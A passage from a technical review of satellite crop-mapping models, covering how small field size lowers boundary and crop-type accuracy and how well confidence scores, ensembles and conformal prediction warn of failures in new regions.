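| 0.1 ha | 30 m | 4 | 4 (100%) | 0 |
| 5 ha | 30 m | 64 | 28 (44%) | 36 |

With 30-metre pixels, the small field has no pixel of its own, so a classifier never sees its crop unmixed.

Position errors also lower measured accuracy more when fields are small. Studies of field boundaries usually count a field as found if the intersection over union (IoU) is at least 0.5. IoU is the area the predicted and true fields share, divided by the area they cover together. If a prediction has the right shape but lies one 10-metre pixel too far north and one too far east, its IoU is 0.84 for the 5-hectare field, which counts as found, and 0.30 for the 0.1-hectare field, which counts as missed.

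### Field boundaries in 24 countries

In *Fields of The World*, Kerner, Chaudhari and colleagues (2024) built a benchmark for models that outline fields, with 1.6 million field outlines from 24 countries and two Sentinel-2 images of each place from different times in the season. They trained one network on all the countries and tested it on separate areas of each. It detected 58% of the fields in France, where fields average 5.7 hectares. The share was no higher in South Africa, at 55%, though fields there average 13.8 hectares. It was only 20% in Slovenia, where fields average 0.64 hectares, and was also low in several countries with many small farms: 20% in Cambodia, 13% in Vietnam, 10% in Kenya and 6% in India.

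The network was trained on labelled fields from each of these countries, so a lack of local labels does not fully explain the low scores. The benchmark may also overstate the model's accuracy in cloudy areas, because Kerner and colleagues dropped places without a nearly cloud-free image.

In the same study, a model trained only on data from the Netherlands found almost no fields in Cambodia and Vietnam, with an IoU of 0.04 measured over all pixels. Further training on local labels helped the model recognise farmland there, raising the IoU to 0.48, but it still found only 18% of individual fields.

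IoU over all pixels can hide this failure. Another version of the network learned only to separate field from background, with no boundary class. In Cambodia its pixel IoU was 0.76, against 0.43 for the version with a boundary class, yet it found practically no individual fields because it merged neighbouring fields into large blocks.

### What PRUE changed

Muhawenayo and colleagues used the same benchmark to build PRUE, a model that is less affected by changes in its input images. They used a larger network and a different loss function (the measure of error that training minimises), and gave more weight to boundary pixels. During training, they varied the brightness and scale of the images and shuffled the order of the two dates. The table compares PRUE with the earlier baseline, and its F1 score counts whole fields.

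| Country | Baseline pixel IoU | PRUE pixel IoU | Baseline field F1 | PRUE field F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| South Africa | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.53 | 0.54 |
| France | 0.79 | 0.83 | 0.55 | 0.63 |
| Slovenia | 0.58 | 0.68 | 0.24 | 0.33 |
| Cambodia | 0.40 | 0.66 | 0.19 | 0.36 |
| Vietnam | 0.46 | 0.67 | 0.15 | 0.22 |
| Portugal | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.03 |

PRUE nearly doubled the field F1 in Cambodia, so the old score was below what the image resolution allows. Cambodia and Vietnam still score far below France. Portugal did not improve, and its scores are so far below Slovenia's that field size is unlikely to be the only cause. Faulty labels or badly timed images may also contribute.

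Muhawenayo and colleagues also measured how much field F1 each model lost when they changed the test images to imitate common deployment mistakes, such as loading the two dates in the wrong order or scaling the pixel values differently. Kerner and colleagues, for example, divided stored values by 3,000, so an uncorrected Sentinel-2 offset would add 0.33 to every input.

| Model | Field F1 | Loss with dates swapped | Loss with new brightness | Loss with new scale |
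|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.39 | 0.07 | 0.04 | 0.15 |
| Baseline with new loss function | 0.44 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.36 |
| PRUE | 0.47 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.01 |

The new loss function alone made the model more accurate on the benchmark but far more fragile, and it lost most of its accuracy when the scale changed. Anyone choosing between the first two models by benchmark score would have picked the more fragile one.

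The last test concerns position. Large maps are assembled from small tiles, and a network may label the same pixel differently depending on where the tile's edges fall. Muhawenayo and colleagues cut four overlapping crops from the corners of an image, ran the model on each, and compared the labels in the area that all four share:

consistency = pixels with the same label in all four crops / pixels in the shared area

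Consistency averaged 0.93 for the baseline and 0.95 for PRUE. An operator could compute it anywhere because it needs no labels, but it is only a partial guide to accuracy. Across countries, it accounted for 48% of the variation in field F1 for the baseline and only 30% for PRUE. A model can also be consistently wrong. One of the simpler networks tested had a consistency of 0.99 but a field F1 of 0.14, and a model that labelled every pixel as background would have a consistency of 1. Low consistency is therefore a reason to inspect a map, but a high score doesn't show that the map is right.

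PRUE's national maps show why such inspection is needed. The model mapped 180,000 fields in Rwanda in 2023 and 260,000 in 2024, a 44% increase that is unlikely to reflect a real change in farming. In South Africa, the median mapped field covered only 0.07 to 0.08 hectares, about eight pixels, while the benchmark's average was 13.8 hectares. A median can be far below an average, but a gap this large suggests that the map contains many field fragments. Muhawenayo and colleagues leave checking the maps' accuracy against independent data to future work.

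### Crop type in small fields

Field size also affects models that identify crops. Goyal and colleagues grouped their Indian and American fields by area and compared classifiers in each group. Classifiers using NDVI features lost about 0.30 in F1 on fields below 0.1 hectares, which make up a third of the Indian fields. Those using AlphaEarth embeddings scored 0.75 or above on fields larger than 0.2 hectares. These scores give more weight to common crops than macro-F1 does.

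The team had already removed a 5-metre strip from the inside edge of each Indian field to reduce mixing. In a square field of 0.1 hectares, this leaves less than half the area, or about five pixels. With so few pixels to average, one cloudy or slightly misplaced pixel can shift the whole field's NDVI.

The comparison cannot show how field size affects accuracy across the full range, because all the fields below 0.5 hectares were Indian and all those above 5 hectares were American. The American "fields" were also patches of uniform crop taken from the Cropland Data Layer, the largest covering more than 19,000 hectares, and such patches are probably easier to classify. Only comparisons among the Indian groups test the effect of size without also changing the continent.

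### Separating size, sensor and region

Field size, sensor and region usually change together because farming systems and data sources differ between countries. Kerner and colleagues cite average field sizes of 1.6 hectares in sub-Saharan Africa and 121 hectares in North America. Small farms often grow different crops from large ones, under cloudier skies, and fewer of them appear in registers. Aerial images often come from national agencies, so images of another country can come from a different provider.

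A study can isolate the sensor's effect by comparing images of the same place from two different sensors, as Kasmi and colleagues did, or by altering one property of an image, as in the tests of Prithvi and PRUE. Comparing real images includes every difference between the sensors but doesn't show which one affects accuracy. Altering an image tests a single difference, though the artificial change may not resemble a real difference between sensors.

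Researchers can isolate the effect of field size by coarsening images of large fields. Averaging blocks of seven by seven Sentinel-2 pixels leaves a 5-hectare field about three pixels wide, the same pixel width as a 0.1-hectare field in the original image. The place, crop and season stay the same, so any loss of accuracy comes from the coarser resolution.

They can also compare fields of equal size in different regions. The table uses invented accuracies for a model trained in region A.

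| Region | Accuracy on large fields | Accuracy on small fields | Share of small fields | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 70% | 10% | 88% |
| B | 80% | 60% | 90% | 62% |

Accuracy falls by 26 points from region A to region B, but only by 10 for fields of the same size. The other 16 points are lost because region B has more small fields. An operator who knows the field sizes in region B could predict that 16-point loss using only region A's labels, but would need labels from region B to measure the remaining 10 points.

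## Confidence scores and uncertainty estimates

A crop classifier's confidence is the easiest signal for an operator to monitor, because it comes with every prediction and needs no labels. Users also want to see it. Young, Gabtraupov and colleagues (2026) surveyed 11 ecology and conservation researchers in *How Usable Are Geospatial Foundation Models?* Of the ten who said what would matter most for trusting a model's output, five chose a clear display of where the model is confident and where it is uncertain, and three chose high accuracy on benchmarks.

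Developers seldom check whether a model's confidence scores are accurate. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026) searched 152 papers that present geospatial foundation models and found no calibration metric in any of them. In *Geospatial foundation models and deep learning for climate resilience*, Farajpoor and Narimani (2026) reviewed 137 studies of floods, fires and other hazards. Of these, 98 tested a model outside its training distribution, but only 16 used any method for estimating uncertainty.

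### Softmax confidence and entropy

The last layer of a classifier computes a score z for each class. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities that add up to 1:

p(c) = exp(z(c)) / Σ exp(z(k)), summing over all classes k

Suppose a pixel scores 3 for maize, 1 for wheat and 0 for soybean. The probabilities are 84%, 11% and 4%, so the classifier predicts maize with a confidence of 0.84.

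Confidence uses only the largest probability. Predictive entropy uses all of them:

H = −Σ p(c) ln p(c)

Entropy is 0 when one class has all the probability and highest when every class has the same share. The maximum is 1.10 for three classes and 2.56 for Prithvi's 13. The maize pixel has an entropy of 0.52. Two pixels with the same confidence can differ in entropy. Probabilities of 60%, 40% and 0% give 0.67, while 60%, 20% and 20% give 0.95.

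Entropy can be a useful quality flag in the region a map was built for. *Tree crop mapping of South America reveals links to deforestation and conservation* (2026) presents a map with an entropy value for each pixel. Against independent reference labels, the model's confidence differed from its accuracy by an average of 8.1 percentage points (its expected calibration error, or ECE).

Neither quantity measures how familiar an input is. A classifier learns a boundary between classes from its training data, but that boundary also extends into regions where it had no data. Suppose a classifier separates maize from soybean by NDVI alone, and the difference between its two class scores is 10 × (NDVI − 0.5). Its training fields had NDVI values between 0.3 and 0.7. At 0.7, the difference is 2 and the confidence is 88%. Subtracting the Sentinel-2 offset twice can produce an impossible NDVI of 1.40,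 where the difference is 9 and the confidence is 99.99%.

Deep networks often behave the same way, because their scores usually keep growing as an input moves away from the training data. The softmax also has no option for "none of these". If a region grows a crop that wasn't in the training data, the probabilities still add up to 1 over the crops that were.

### Temperature scaling, dropout and ensembles

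Temperature scaling is the simplest correction for overconfidence. It divides every score by the same number T before the softmax:

p(c) = exp(z(c)/T) / Σ exp(z(k)/T)

With T = 2, the maize pixel's probabilities become 63%, 23% and 14%. The predicted crop stays the same, so the map does not change. Developers choose the T that gives the correct classes the highest probability on a set of labelled examples. The correction therefore suits data like those examples, but they apply the same T to every later input, however unusual.

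Other methods try to measure gaps in what the model has learned. *Uncertainty evaluation of segmentation models* (2025) distinguishes aleatoric from epistemic uncertainty. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from noise in the data, as when a mixed pixel could belong to either of two crops. Epistemic uncertainty is uncertainty about the model itself, and it is high where the training data contains too few examples like the input. More training data reduces epistemic but not aleatoric uncertainty.

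A deep ensemble estimates epistemic uncertainty by comparing the predictions of several networks trained separately on the same labels from different random starting weights. The networks tend to agree where the labels constrain them and may disagree elsewhere. Monte Carlo dropout approximates this with less computation. Dropout switches off a random share of a network's units at each training step, and developers normally turn it off for prediction. Monte Carlo dropout leaves it on and runs each input through the network many times. Each run uses a slightly different network, which in effect gives an ensemble without retraining, as *Data-SUITE* (2022) explains.

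With either method, the final prediction is the average of the members' probabilities. Gonzalez-Calabuig, Cohrs and colleagues (2025), in *SHRUG-FM*, use a standard formula to split the entropy of this average into two parts:

entropy of the average = average entropy of the members + mutual information

The average entropy represents aleatoric uncertainty. Mutual information measures disagreement between ensemble members and represents epistemic uncertainty. The table shows the formula applied to two pixels, using two possible crops and two ensemble members for each.

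| Member 1 | Member 2 | Average | Entropy of the average | Average entropy | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% / 50% | 50% / 50% | 50% / 50% | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0 |
| 95% / 5% | 5% / 95% | 50% / 50% | 0.69 | 0.20 | 0.49 |

Both pixels have the same predictive entropy, but only the second pixel's entropy indicates that the model lacks knowledge. The ensemble members all classify the first pixel as ambiguous.

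Agreement among the members of an ensemble doesn't prove that a prediction is right, because they all learned from the same labels. Under a concept shift, as with the two barleys, every member may confidently predict the same wrong crop.

*Prediction intervals for Deep Neural Networks* (2020) notes that dropout's reliability depends heavily on the share of units switched off. Farag, Hoxha and colleagues (2026), in *ST-LoRA*, describe dropout as prone to overconfidence on unfamiliar inputs. Ensembles need more computing, since five networks take five times as much to train and run as one. Farag and colleagues reduce this by saving several versions of small add-on modules during a single training run, while the large network underneath stays the same. They tested the method on close-up images of cauliflower and sweet pepper, so its value for satellite maps is unknown.

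### Eight sites in and out of season

Kolluru and colleagues tested whether confidence or dropout entropy reveals a collapse in the accuracy of Prithvi, the crop model trained on United States labels. For each of eight sites, they gave the model two sets of three images, one that matched the local growing season and one that did not. The place, reference map and year stayed the same.

The entropy was calculated from 20 runs of the model with 10% dropout. The released model has dropout only in its prediction head, the small part that turns the network's internal features into crop classes, so the runs do not measure uncertainty in the rest of the network.

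| Site | Accuracy in season | Accuracy out of season | Confidence in season | Confidence out of season | Entropy in season | Entropy out of season |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kearney, Nebraska | 0.844 | 0.359 | 0.846 | 0.760 | 0.484 | 0.763 |
| Urbana, Illinois | 0.761 | 0.102 | 0.779 | 0.565 | 0.676 | 1.239 |
| Santa Maria, Brazil | 0.690 | 0.433 | 0.749 | 0.619 | 0.773 | 1.086 |
| Wichita Falls, Texas | 0.688 | 0.559 | 0.658 | 0.635 | 1.052 | 1.119 |
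| Rainy River, Canada | 0.642 | 0.477 | 0.666 | 0.606 | 0.898 | 1.205 |
| Thizy-les-Bourgs, France | 0.562 | 0.532 | 0.589 | 0.560 | 1.142 | 1.315 |
| Dimmitt, Texas | 0.455 | 0.229 | 0.568 | 0.524 | 1.258 | 1.361 |
| Giurgiu, Romania | 0.430 | 0.187 | 0.616 | 0.610 | 1.104 | 1.165 |

At Kearney, accuracy fell by 48 points but mean confidence fell by only 9. At Giurgiu, accuracy fell by 24 points and mean confidence by less than 1. Expected calibration error (ECE) rose at every site except Thizy-les-Bourgs, where accuracy hardly fell. At Kearney, for example, ECE rose from 0.004 to 0.401.

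Kolluru and colleagues found that pixels misclassified with a confidence of at least 0.50 covered between 12% of the scene (Thizy-les-Bourgs) and 51% (Kearney and Urbana). A confidence of 0.50 is not especially high, but some errors had much higher confidence. At Kearney, the class "other" grew from under 1% of the scene to 39%, with a mean confidence of 0.77, and almost none of it was correct. An operator who compared the class areas with those of an earlier map would have noticed this jump without any labels.

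The failure mostly affected crops. Out of season, the F1 scores of crop classes fell to between 12% and 19% of their in-season values, while classes such as open water and developed land kept 66% to 93% of theirs. Water looks much the same all year, but out-of-season images lack the growth curve that distinguishes one crop from another.

### Dropout entropy compared with confidence

Kolluru and colleagues conclude that dropout entropy flagged the accuracy loss at all eight sites while confidence failed to flag it at seven, and they recommend replacing confidence with dropout or ensemble uncertainty. But they judge the two signals by different standards. They count any rise in entropy as a success, but they count confidence as failing wherever expected calibration error (ECE) rose, which happens unless confidence falls about as far as accuracy. Entropy rose and mean confidence fell at all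 eight sites, so by direction alone the two signals did equally well.

A larger rise in entropy did not always mean a larger loss of accuracy. Entropy rose by 0.17 at Thizy-les-Bourgs, where accuracy fell by 3 points, but by only 0.06 at Giurgiu, where accuracy fell by 24 points. The fall in confidence ranks the eight sites by accuracy loss slightly better than the rise in entropy does, with rank correlations of 0.69 and 0.52 (1 means the same order and 0 means no relation). Eight sites are too few to show that confidence is the better indicator.

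An operator in a new place usually has only one set of images and must compare its entropy with a fixed threshold. No threshold separates the good sets from the bad ones. Entropy is lower for Kearney out of season (0.763) than for Santa Maria in season (0.773), even though accuracy is also lower for Kearney (0.359, compared with 0.690). A threshold low enough to flag Kearney out of season would also flag six of the eight in-season sets. A threshold of 1.15 would raise only one false alarm, at Dimmitt, but would miss the out-of-season sets from Kearney, Santa Maria and Wichita Falls.

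AUROC summarises how well a signal separates two groups across all possible thresholds. Entropy has an AUROC of 0.78 for telling out-of-season sets from in-season ones, and confidence has 0.75. An operator may care more about accuracy than about the season, and both signals have an AUROC of 0.75 for finding the sets on which the model was right less than half the time. This is better than guessing, but it gives no reason to prefer entropy for this purpose.

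Both signals work much better when the images are well timed. In season, they rank the eight sites almost exactly by accuracy, with a rank correlation of 0.90, and the sites with an entropy above 1.1 are exactly those with an accuracy below 0.6. Out of season, the correlations drop to 0.17 for entropy and 0.24 for confidence. Confidence may therefore be a fair guide to how hard a new region is for the model when the images contain the information the model needs, but it was misleading when that information was missing.

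A baseline from the same site would help, since both signals changed in the expected direction at every site. But an operator would need to know the local growing season to obtain one for this experiment, and could then just check the image dates. A baseline could be more useful for changes that a crop calendar does not reveal, such as new processing software, but this experiment did not test them. It also included only one in-season set per site, and a rise of 0.06, as at Giurgiu, may be no larger than the normal difference between two well-timed sets.

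Entropy and confidence probably gave such similar results because they were computed from nearly the same probabilities. In individual dropout runs, the predicted class matched the ordinary prediction for 98.2% to 99.6% of pixels. If the probabilities changed as little as the predicted classes, the average of 20 runs was close to the ordinary softmax output, whose entropy an operator can compute without dropout. Kolluru and colleagues compared dropout entropy with softmax confidence but not with softmax entropy, so the experiment does not show that dropout contributed anything. Mutual information would have tested this more directly because it isolates the disagreement between runs.

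### Sixteen encoders under cloud, noise and blur

Lehmann and colleagues tested confidence on a wider range of models, using 16 encoders, the parts of a network that turn an image into an embedding. Eight were trained on satellite or aerial images and seven on ordinary photographs, while the last used random, untrained filters. They froze each encoder and trained a simple classifier on its embeddings, using four datasets in which every image has one label, such as a type of land use. They then added artificial clouds, sensor noise or motion blur to the test images at five levels of severity.

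The two trained groups performed almost equally well on clean images. The satellite encoders had an average accuracy of 0.847 and an ECE of 0.034, compared with 0.839 and 0.038 for the photograph encoders. The corruptions lowered accuracy sharply. The table gives the average accuracy over all 16 encoders, which was 0.84 on clean images.

| Corruption | Accuracy at level 3 | Accuracy at level 5 |
|---|---|---|
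| Clouds and shadows | 0.34 | 0.15 |
| Sensor noise | 0.15 | 0.08 |
| Motion blur | 0.66 | 0.47 |

Confidence fell much less than accuracy. Almost every encoder became overconfident, and more so at higher cloud levels. At the highest level, expected calibration error (ECE) ranged from 0.32 to 0.82 across the encoders. By level 3, the ranking of encoders by calibration had almost nothing in common with their ranking on clean images. An operator therefore can't use ECE measured in the training region to choose a model with trustworthy confidence.

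The satellite encoders became more overconfident than the photograph encoders under every corruption and at every level. With level 3 clouds, their average expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.40, against 0.24 for the photograph encoders. Lehmann and colleagues suggest that pretraining on satellite images produces rigid embeddings, which change little when the image degrades. On a scale where 1 means the arrangement of the embeddings stayed the same, the satellite encoders scored about 0.82 and the photograph encoders 0.61. If a cloudy image gets nearly the same embedding as a clear one, the classifier's confidence will stay nearly the same too.

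The evidence for this explanation is a correlation across a few encoders. One satellite encoder, Panopticon, had rigid embeddings but was the least overconfident of all. The satellite and photograph encoders also differ in size, design and training methods. For example, developers of photograph encoders often blur images or change their colours during training, which may have prepared those encoders for the test.

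These corruptions imitate poor images of familiar places. They do not introduce new crops, calendars or class definitions, so the results may not carry over to a clear image of a new region. An operator can also detect the strongest corruptions more easily without confidence scores, since a cloud mask would reject a fully clouded image. All the classifiers used frozen encoders, and fine-tuning the whole network might change how its confidence behaves.

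### Attempts to repair confidence

Lehmann and colleagues tried three repairs on the same datasets. They fitted temperature scaling to 400 clean images, because an operator would not have labelled examples of the corrupted ones. With level 3 clouds, scaling barely changed the satellite encoders' average ECE, which went from 0.400 to 0.403. For the photograph encoders, ECE rose slightly, from 0.241 to 0.251. A temperature that suits clean images is too low when accuracy has fallen by 50 points.

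Ensembles of five classifiers helped somewhat at level 3 but still left large errors. For Prithvi, the ensemble lowered ECE by 0.026 at level 3 and raised it by 0.027 at level 5. All five classifiers used the same frozen encoder, so if it gives a cloudy image an embedding similar to those seen in training, every classifier receives that embedding and their predictions differ little. An ensemble of complete networks might do better but would need much more compute.

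The last repair replaced the simple classifier with a Gaussian process, a statistical model that considers many possible functions instead of fitting a single one. This roughly halved ECE under heavy cloud at similar accuracy, but tripled it on clean images, from about 0.036 to 0.108. An operator who adopted it would therefore get less reliable confidence scores in ordinary conditions. The Gaussian process was also harder to train, and the team's first version gave unstable results with several encoders.

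### Leaving out uncertain predictions

Even badly calibrated confidence can be useful if wrong predictions have lower confidence than correct ones. The operator can then leave the least confident predictions off the map or send them to a human expert, a practice called abstention. Lehmann and colleagues dropped the 10% of predictions with the lowest confidence and measured the accuracy of the rest. The improvement in accuracy shrank towards zero as the corruptions grew stronger, and for a few encoders accuracy fell slightly.

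Part of this decline follows arithmetically from the lower starting accuracy. If the uncertainty estimates ranked predictions perfectly, dropping the most uncertain 10% would remove only errors. This would raise an accuracy of 0.84 to 0.93, but an accuracy of 0.15 only to 0.17, because most of the remaining predictions would still be wrong.

The team also scored how well confidence ranked the predictions across every possible share of dropped predictions. The score is 0 for a perfect ranking, and it worsened from 0.038 on clean images to 0.187 with level 3 clouds and 0.201 at level 5. A random ranking at the same average accuracies would score at most about 0.15, 0.37 and 0.28, respectively, so confidence was probably still somewhat informative at level 3, but much less than on clean images. The hardest errors to catch had a confidence above 0.9 and occurred on images whose embeddings had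 moved unusually far. They made up about 10% of the test images overall, 14% for satellite encoders and 6% for photograph encoders.

Disagreement between ensemble members gave better results in a study of disaster mapping. Gonzalez-Calabuig and colleagues trained ensembles to map burn scars, floods and landslides from satellite images. They counted an image as a failure if its F1 score was below 0.6, or below 0.5 for landslides. The table shows how many failures remained after they dropped the most uncertain half of the images.

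| Task | Failures among all images | Failures after dropping by average entropy | Failures after dropping by mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burn scars | 33% | 24% | 14% |
| Floods | 21% | 11% | 11% |
| Landslides | 53% | 47% | 41% |

Mutual information was far better than average entropy for burn scars, but the two were equal for floods. The landslide result is based on only 68 test images. All the burn scars were in the United States, as were the training images, so that test did not involve a new country.

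Kolluru and colleagues cite this study as evidence that an operator needs ensemble or epistemic uncertainty because one model's confidence is not enough. The burn-scar result supports them if average entropy is treated as a single model's uncertainty. But mutual information performed best there, whereas Kolluru and colleagues measured total entropy. Dropping half of the images is also impractical for some users. A disaster agency might have experts check the dropped images, but a ministry that needs to estimate national crop area cannot leave out half the country.

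### Uncertainty learned during pretraining

Training and running an ensemble for every new task takes a lot of computation, so in *On the Generalization of Representation Uncertainty in Earth Observation*, Kondylatos, Bountos and colleagues (2025) tested an uncertainty estimate that users can apply to new images without further training. They trained a classifier on a large satellite or aerial dataset and froze it, then trained a small second network to predict from image embeddings which images would give the classifier the largest errors. The second network's output on a new image is the uncertainty score.

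The scores transferred well to new places. Networks trained on images of France or Europe ranked aerial images of forests in Chile and New Zealand better than chance, meaning that images with low scores tended to have embeddings close to those of images with similar content. Networks trained on ordinary photographs did worse than chance. The scores were most reliable when the new images had about the same resolution as the training images.

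The team then trained separate models for each new dataset and removed the images with the highest uncertainty scores. The average error on the remaining images generally fell, but not on a French land-cover dataset, apparently because one score per image hides small areas of high uncertainty. On that dataset, the scores did match the error of the worst pixel in each image.

An operator could use such scores to choose which images to inspect first. They are less suited to detecting the collapse of a whole map, because their scale depends on the network that produced them. The tests compared images only within a dataset, so they do not show whether the average score rises in a region where a transferred model fails. The models whose errors were measured had also been trained on labels from the new datasets, which an operator in an unlabelled region does not have.

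### Ensembles in crop mapping

Few studies show whether disagreement among ensemble members reveals a crop model's failure in a new region. *A Deep Learning Approach to Mapping Irrigation* (2021) used an ensemble to map irrigated land in Montana. The members disagreed strongly on mountain areas and fallow fields that the map wrongly showed as irrigated. Disagreement therefore pointed to some errors, but the study covered a single state and relied partly on visual inspection of the maps.

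*WeedsGalore* (2025) applied a model that separates maize from weeds in drone images to a different field in a different year. A version that also estimates uncertainty recognised the crop better and was better calibrated, and its uncertainty was very high in areas that it misclassified. A farmer could use these uncertainty estimates to avoid spraying where the model might have mistaken maize for weeds. The test covered only one German field, so it provides little evidence about transfer between countries.

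Correcting the timing of the images may improve calibration more than adding an uncertainty method. In *Model-Agnostic, Temperature-Informed Sampling Enhances Cross-Year Crop Mapping with Deep Learning*, Turkoglu, Ledain and Aasen (2025) trained a classifier on one Swiss growing season and tested it on two others. They spaced the images by accumulated warmth instead of calendar date, so each image showed the crops at about the same stage of growth every year. This improved both accuracy and calibration. The test covered only Switzerland, where the crops and class definitions did not change.

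*YieldSAT*, by Miranda, Pathak and colleagues, uses harvest records from 2,173 fields in Argentina, Brazil, Uruguay and Germany. It reports that the performance of yield models can collapse when the distribution of yields changes, and that an ensemble using knowledge of these distribution differences made predictions more accurate. However, improving accuracy does not provide a warning when predictions are bad, and the paper describes using ensembles to study such shifts as an open challenge.

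The 37 scenes that Kolluru and colleagues used could directly test whether disagreement between networks reveals failures in crop type classification. A team could train several complete networks on the same United States labels, run them all on every scene, and check whether they disagree most where accuracy is lowest. The extra computation would be worthwhile only if disagreement identified the failing scenes better than a single network's confidence does.

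## Prediction sets and intervals with promised coverage

Conformal prediction replaces a model's single predicted crop with a set, such as {wheat, barley}, that contains the true crop with a probability the operator chooses beforehand, often 90%. Statisticians call this probability the coverage. For a yield forecast, the method gives an interval, such as 7 to 9 tonnes per hectare. A confidence score comes with no guarantee of how often the model is right. Conformal prediction provides one for any model, but it holds only if new fields resemble the labelled fields used for calibration.

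### How split conformal prediction works

In split conformal prediction, the most common version, the operator sets aside n labelled fields that the model has not trained on, the calibration set. Each field gets a score that is high when the model fits the true crop badly. A simple choice is 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the true crop. The operator sorts the scores from low to high and takes the one at position

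k = (1 − α)(n + 1), rounded up

where α is the accepted share of misses, 0.1 for 90% coverage. This score is the threshold. For a new field, the operator computes the score that each possible crop would have if it were the true one, and outputs every crop whose score does not exceed the threshold. For yield, the score can be the absolute error of the forecast, and the interval is the forecast plus or minus the threshold.

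The guarantee rests on exchangeability. As Sen and Saha explain in *Conformal Prediction for Spatially Dependent Data via Sequential Whitening* (2026), this means that the calibration scores and the new score have the same joint distribution in any order. Independent draws from one population meet this condition. The new score is then equally likely to take any of the n + 1 ranks, so it falls among the lowest k with a probability of at least 1 − α. If no two scores are equal, the probability also has an upper limit:

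1 − α ≤ coverage ≤ 1 − α + 1/(n + 1)

The argument does not require an accurate or well-calibrated model. A poor model simply produces larger sets.

### Coverage in a new region

Suppose the calibration set has 19 fields from the training region, and the model gave their true crops these probabilities:

0.98, 0.97, 0.95, 0.94, 0.92, 0.90, 0.88, 0.85, 0.82, 0.80, 0.76, 0.72, 0.67, 0.62, 0.55, 0.48, 0.40, 0.30, 0.15

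With α = 0.1, k is 18. The 18th score is 1 − 0.30 = 0.70, so a prediction set contains every crop with a probability of at least 0.30. A new field from the same region has an 18 in 20 chance of being covered.

In the deployment region, the model gives the true crop only half as much probability. The set now contains the true crop only where the original probability was at least 0.60. This holds for 14 of 19 such fields, so coverage drops to 74%. Restoring 90% coverage would require raising the threshold to 0.85, which admits every crop with a probability of at least 0.15. But the operator cannot work out the new threshold without labels from the deployment region.

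Coverage can also fall even if no individual score grows, because the guarantee is an average over all fields. If small fields make up a tenth of those in the training region, 90% coverage might consist of 95% on large fields and 45% on small ones. In a new region where small fields make up nine tenths, coverage would then be 50%. *Conformal Prediction Adaptive to Unknown Subpopulation Shifts* (2025) describes this problem for any deployment with a larger share of a harder group, and *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification* (2025) demonstrates it when class proportions change.

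### What the user sees when coverage fails

The table shows four possible outputs for a wheat field, using the threshold from the example.

| Model output | Prediction set | Contains wheat |
|---|---|---|
| Wheat 90%, barley 10% | Wheat | Yes |
| Wheat 45%, barley 40%, rye 15% | Wheat, barley | Yes |
| Wheat, barley, rye and maize 25% each | Empty | No |
| Wheat 10%, barley 90% | Barley | No |

A prediction set with two crops or none shows that the model is unsure. A confident mistake produces a set with one crop, just as a correct prediction does. If most errors in a new region are confident mistakes, coverage collapses while the sets stay small.

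Because the threshold is fixed, the size of these sets depends only on the softmax probabilities and shares their weaknesses. At Giurgiu, Prithvi's accuracy collapsed out of season but its confidence barely changed, so prediction sets would probably have grown very little.

Yield intervals that add and subtract a fixed amount from each prediction have the same width everywhere, so their width gives no warning when errors grow. If errors are normally distributed around zero and grow by 59%, the largest increase in Chakravarty's yield tests, intervals that cover 90% of true yields in the training region cover only 70% in the new one. Methods that let the width vary can give a warning, but only if they produce wider intervals in places where the model's errors are larger.

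### Repairs and what they require

Several methods try to restore coverage after a shift. They need different data from the deployment region and rest on different assumptions.

| Repair | Data from the deployment region | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Weight the calibration fields | Unlabelled images | Inputs relate to crops as in the training region, which contains every kind of input |
| Recalibrate locally | Labelled fields | The labelled fields represent the region |
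| Combine the sets of several source regions | None | The region resembles one source region or a mixture of them |
| Choose the best-matching source region for each field | The field's own image | Inputs relate to crops in the same way everywhere, and each kind of input occurs in some source region |

The weighting method comes from *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (2019). Each calibration field counts in proportion to the density ratio:

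w(x) = density of x in the deployment region / density of x in the training region

The threshold is the score at which the accumulated weight reaches 90% of the total. The total includes the new field's own weight, which the method places at an infinite score. If fields like the new one are rare in the training region, its weight may exceed 10% of the total. No finite threshold then exists, so the set contains every crop, which is a clear warning.

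Weighting also reduces the effective number of calibration fields. *Group-Weighted Conformal Prediction* (2024) covers regions that differ only in the proportions of known groups. Suppose 20 of 200 calibration fields are small, but small fields make up 90% of the deployment region. Each small field gets a weight of 9 and each large one 0.11, so the threshold is about as stable as one from 25 unweighted fields. Estimating these weights for a whole time series is much harder than counting small fields. Under concept shift, as with the two barleys, coverage can fail even if the weights are exact.

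Even when nobody can specify the shift exactly, the distance between the calibration and deployment distributions limits how much coverage can be lost (*Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift*, 2026). In *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport*, Correia and Louizos (2025) estimate such a limit, averaged over all coverage levels, from unlabelled data, using the fact that the true label's score must be one of the scores of the possible labels. For example, if the score is one minus the label's predicted probability, and a pixel has probabilities of 84% for maize, 11% for wheat and 4% for soybean, the true label's score lies between 0.16 and 0.96. Ranges this wide give a loose limit, but they can still use it to choose weights for the calibration examples.

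*Coverage Guarantees for Pseudo-Calibrated Conformal Prediction under Distribution Shift* (Siahkali, Verma and Gupta, 2026) calibrates on unlabelled data from the new setting. It uses the model's own predictions as labels, partly randomising them where the model is uncertain. On standard small-image datasets, this reduced the loss of coverage but made the sets larger. A crop model that confidently mistakes spring barley for winter barley would supply wrong labels with low scores, so the threshold would stay too low.

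Local calibration avoids these difficulties because it measures the new scores directly, and it works even under concept shift. A 90% set or interval needs at least nine labelled fields, because with eight the threshold would be the ninth score, which does not exist.

*Multi-Distribution Robust Conformal Prediction* (Yang and Jin, 2026) computes a prediction set from each source region's calibration data and outputs every label that appears in at least one set. This guarantees coverage in each source region and in any mixture of them, even if the operator doesn't know which region a field comes from. The combined sets can be large, so Yang and Jin also train a shared score that makes them smaller. *Multi-source conformal prediction* (Hore, Chatterjee and Choudhury, 2026) instead picks the source region with the largest share of its training examples near the new input, and gives more weight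 to that region's nearby calibration examples. Its guarantee is approximate but extends beyond mixtures of the source regions. A country with an unfamiliar crop calendar may violate the assumptions of both methods.

### Land use across world regions

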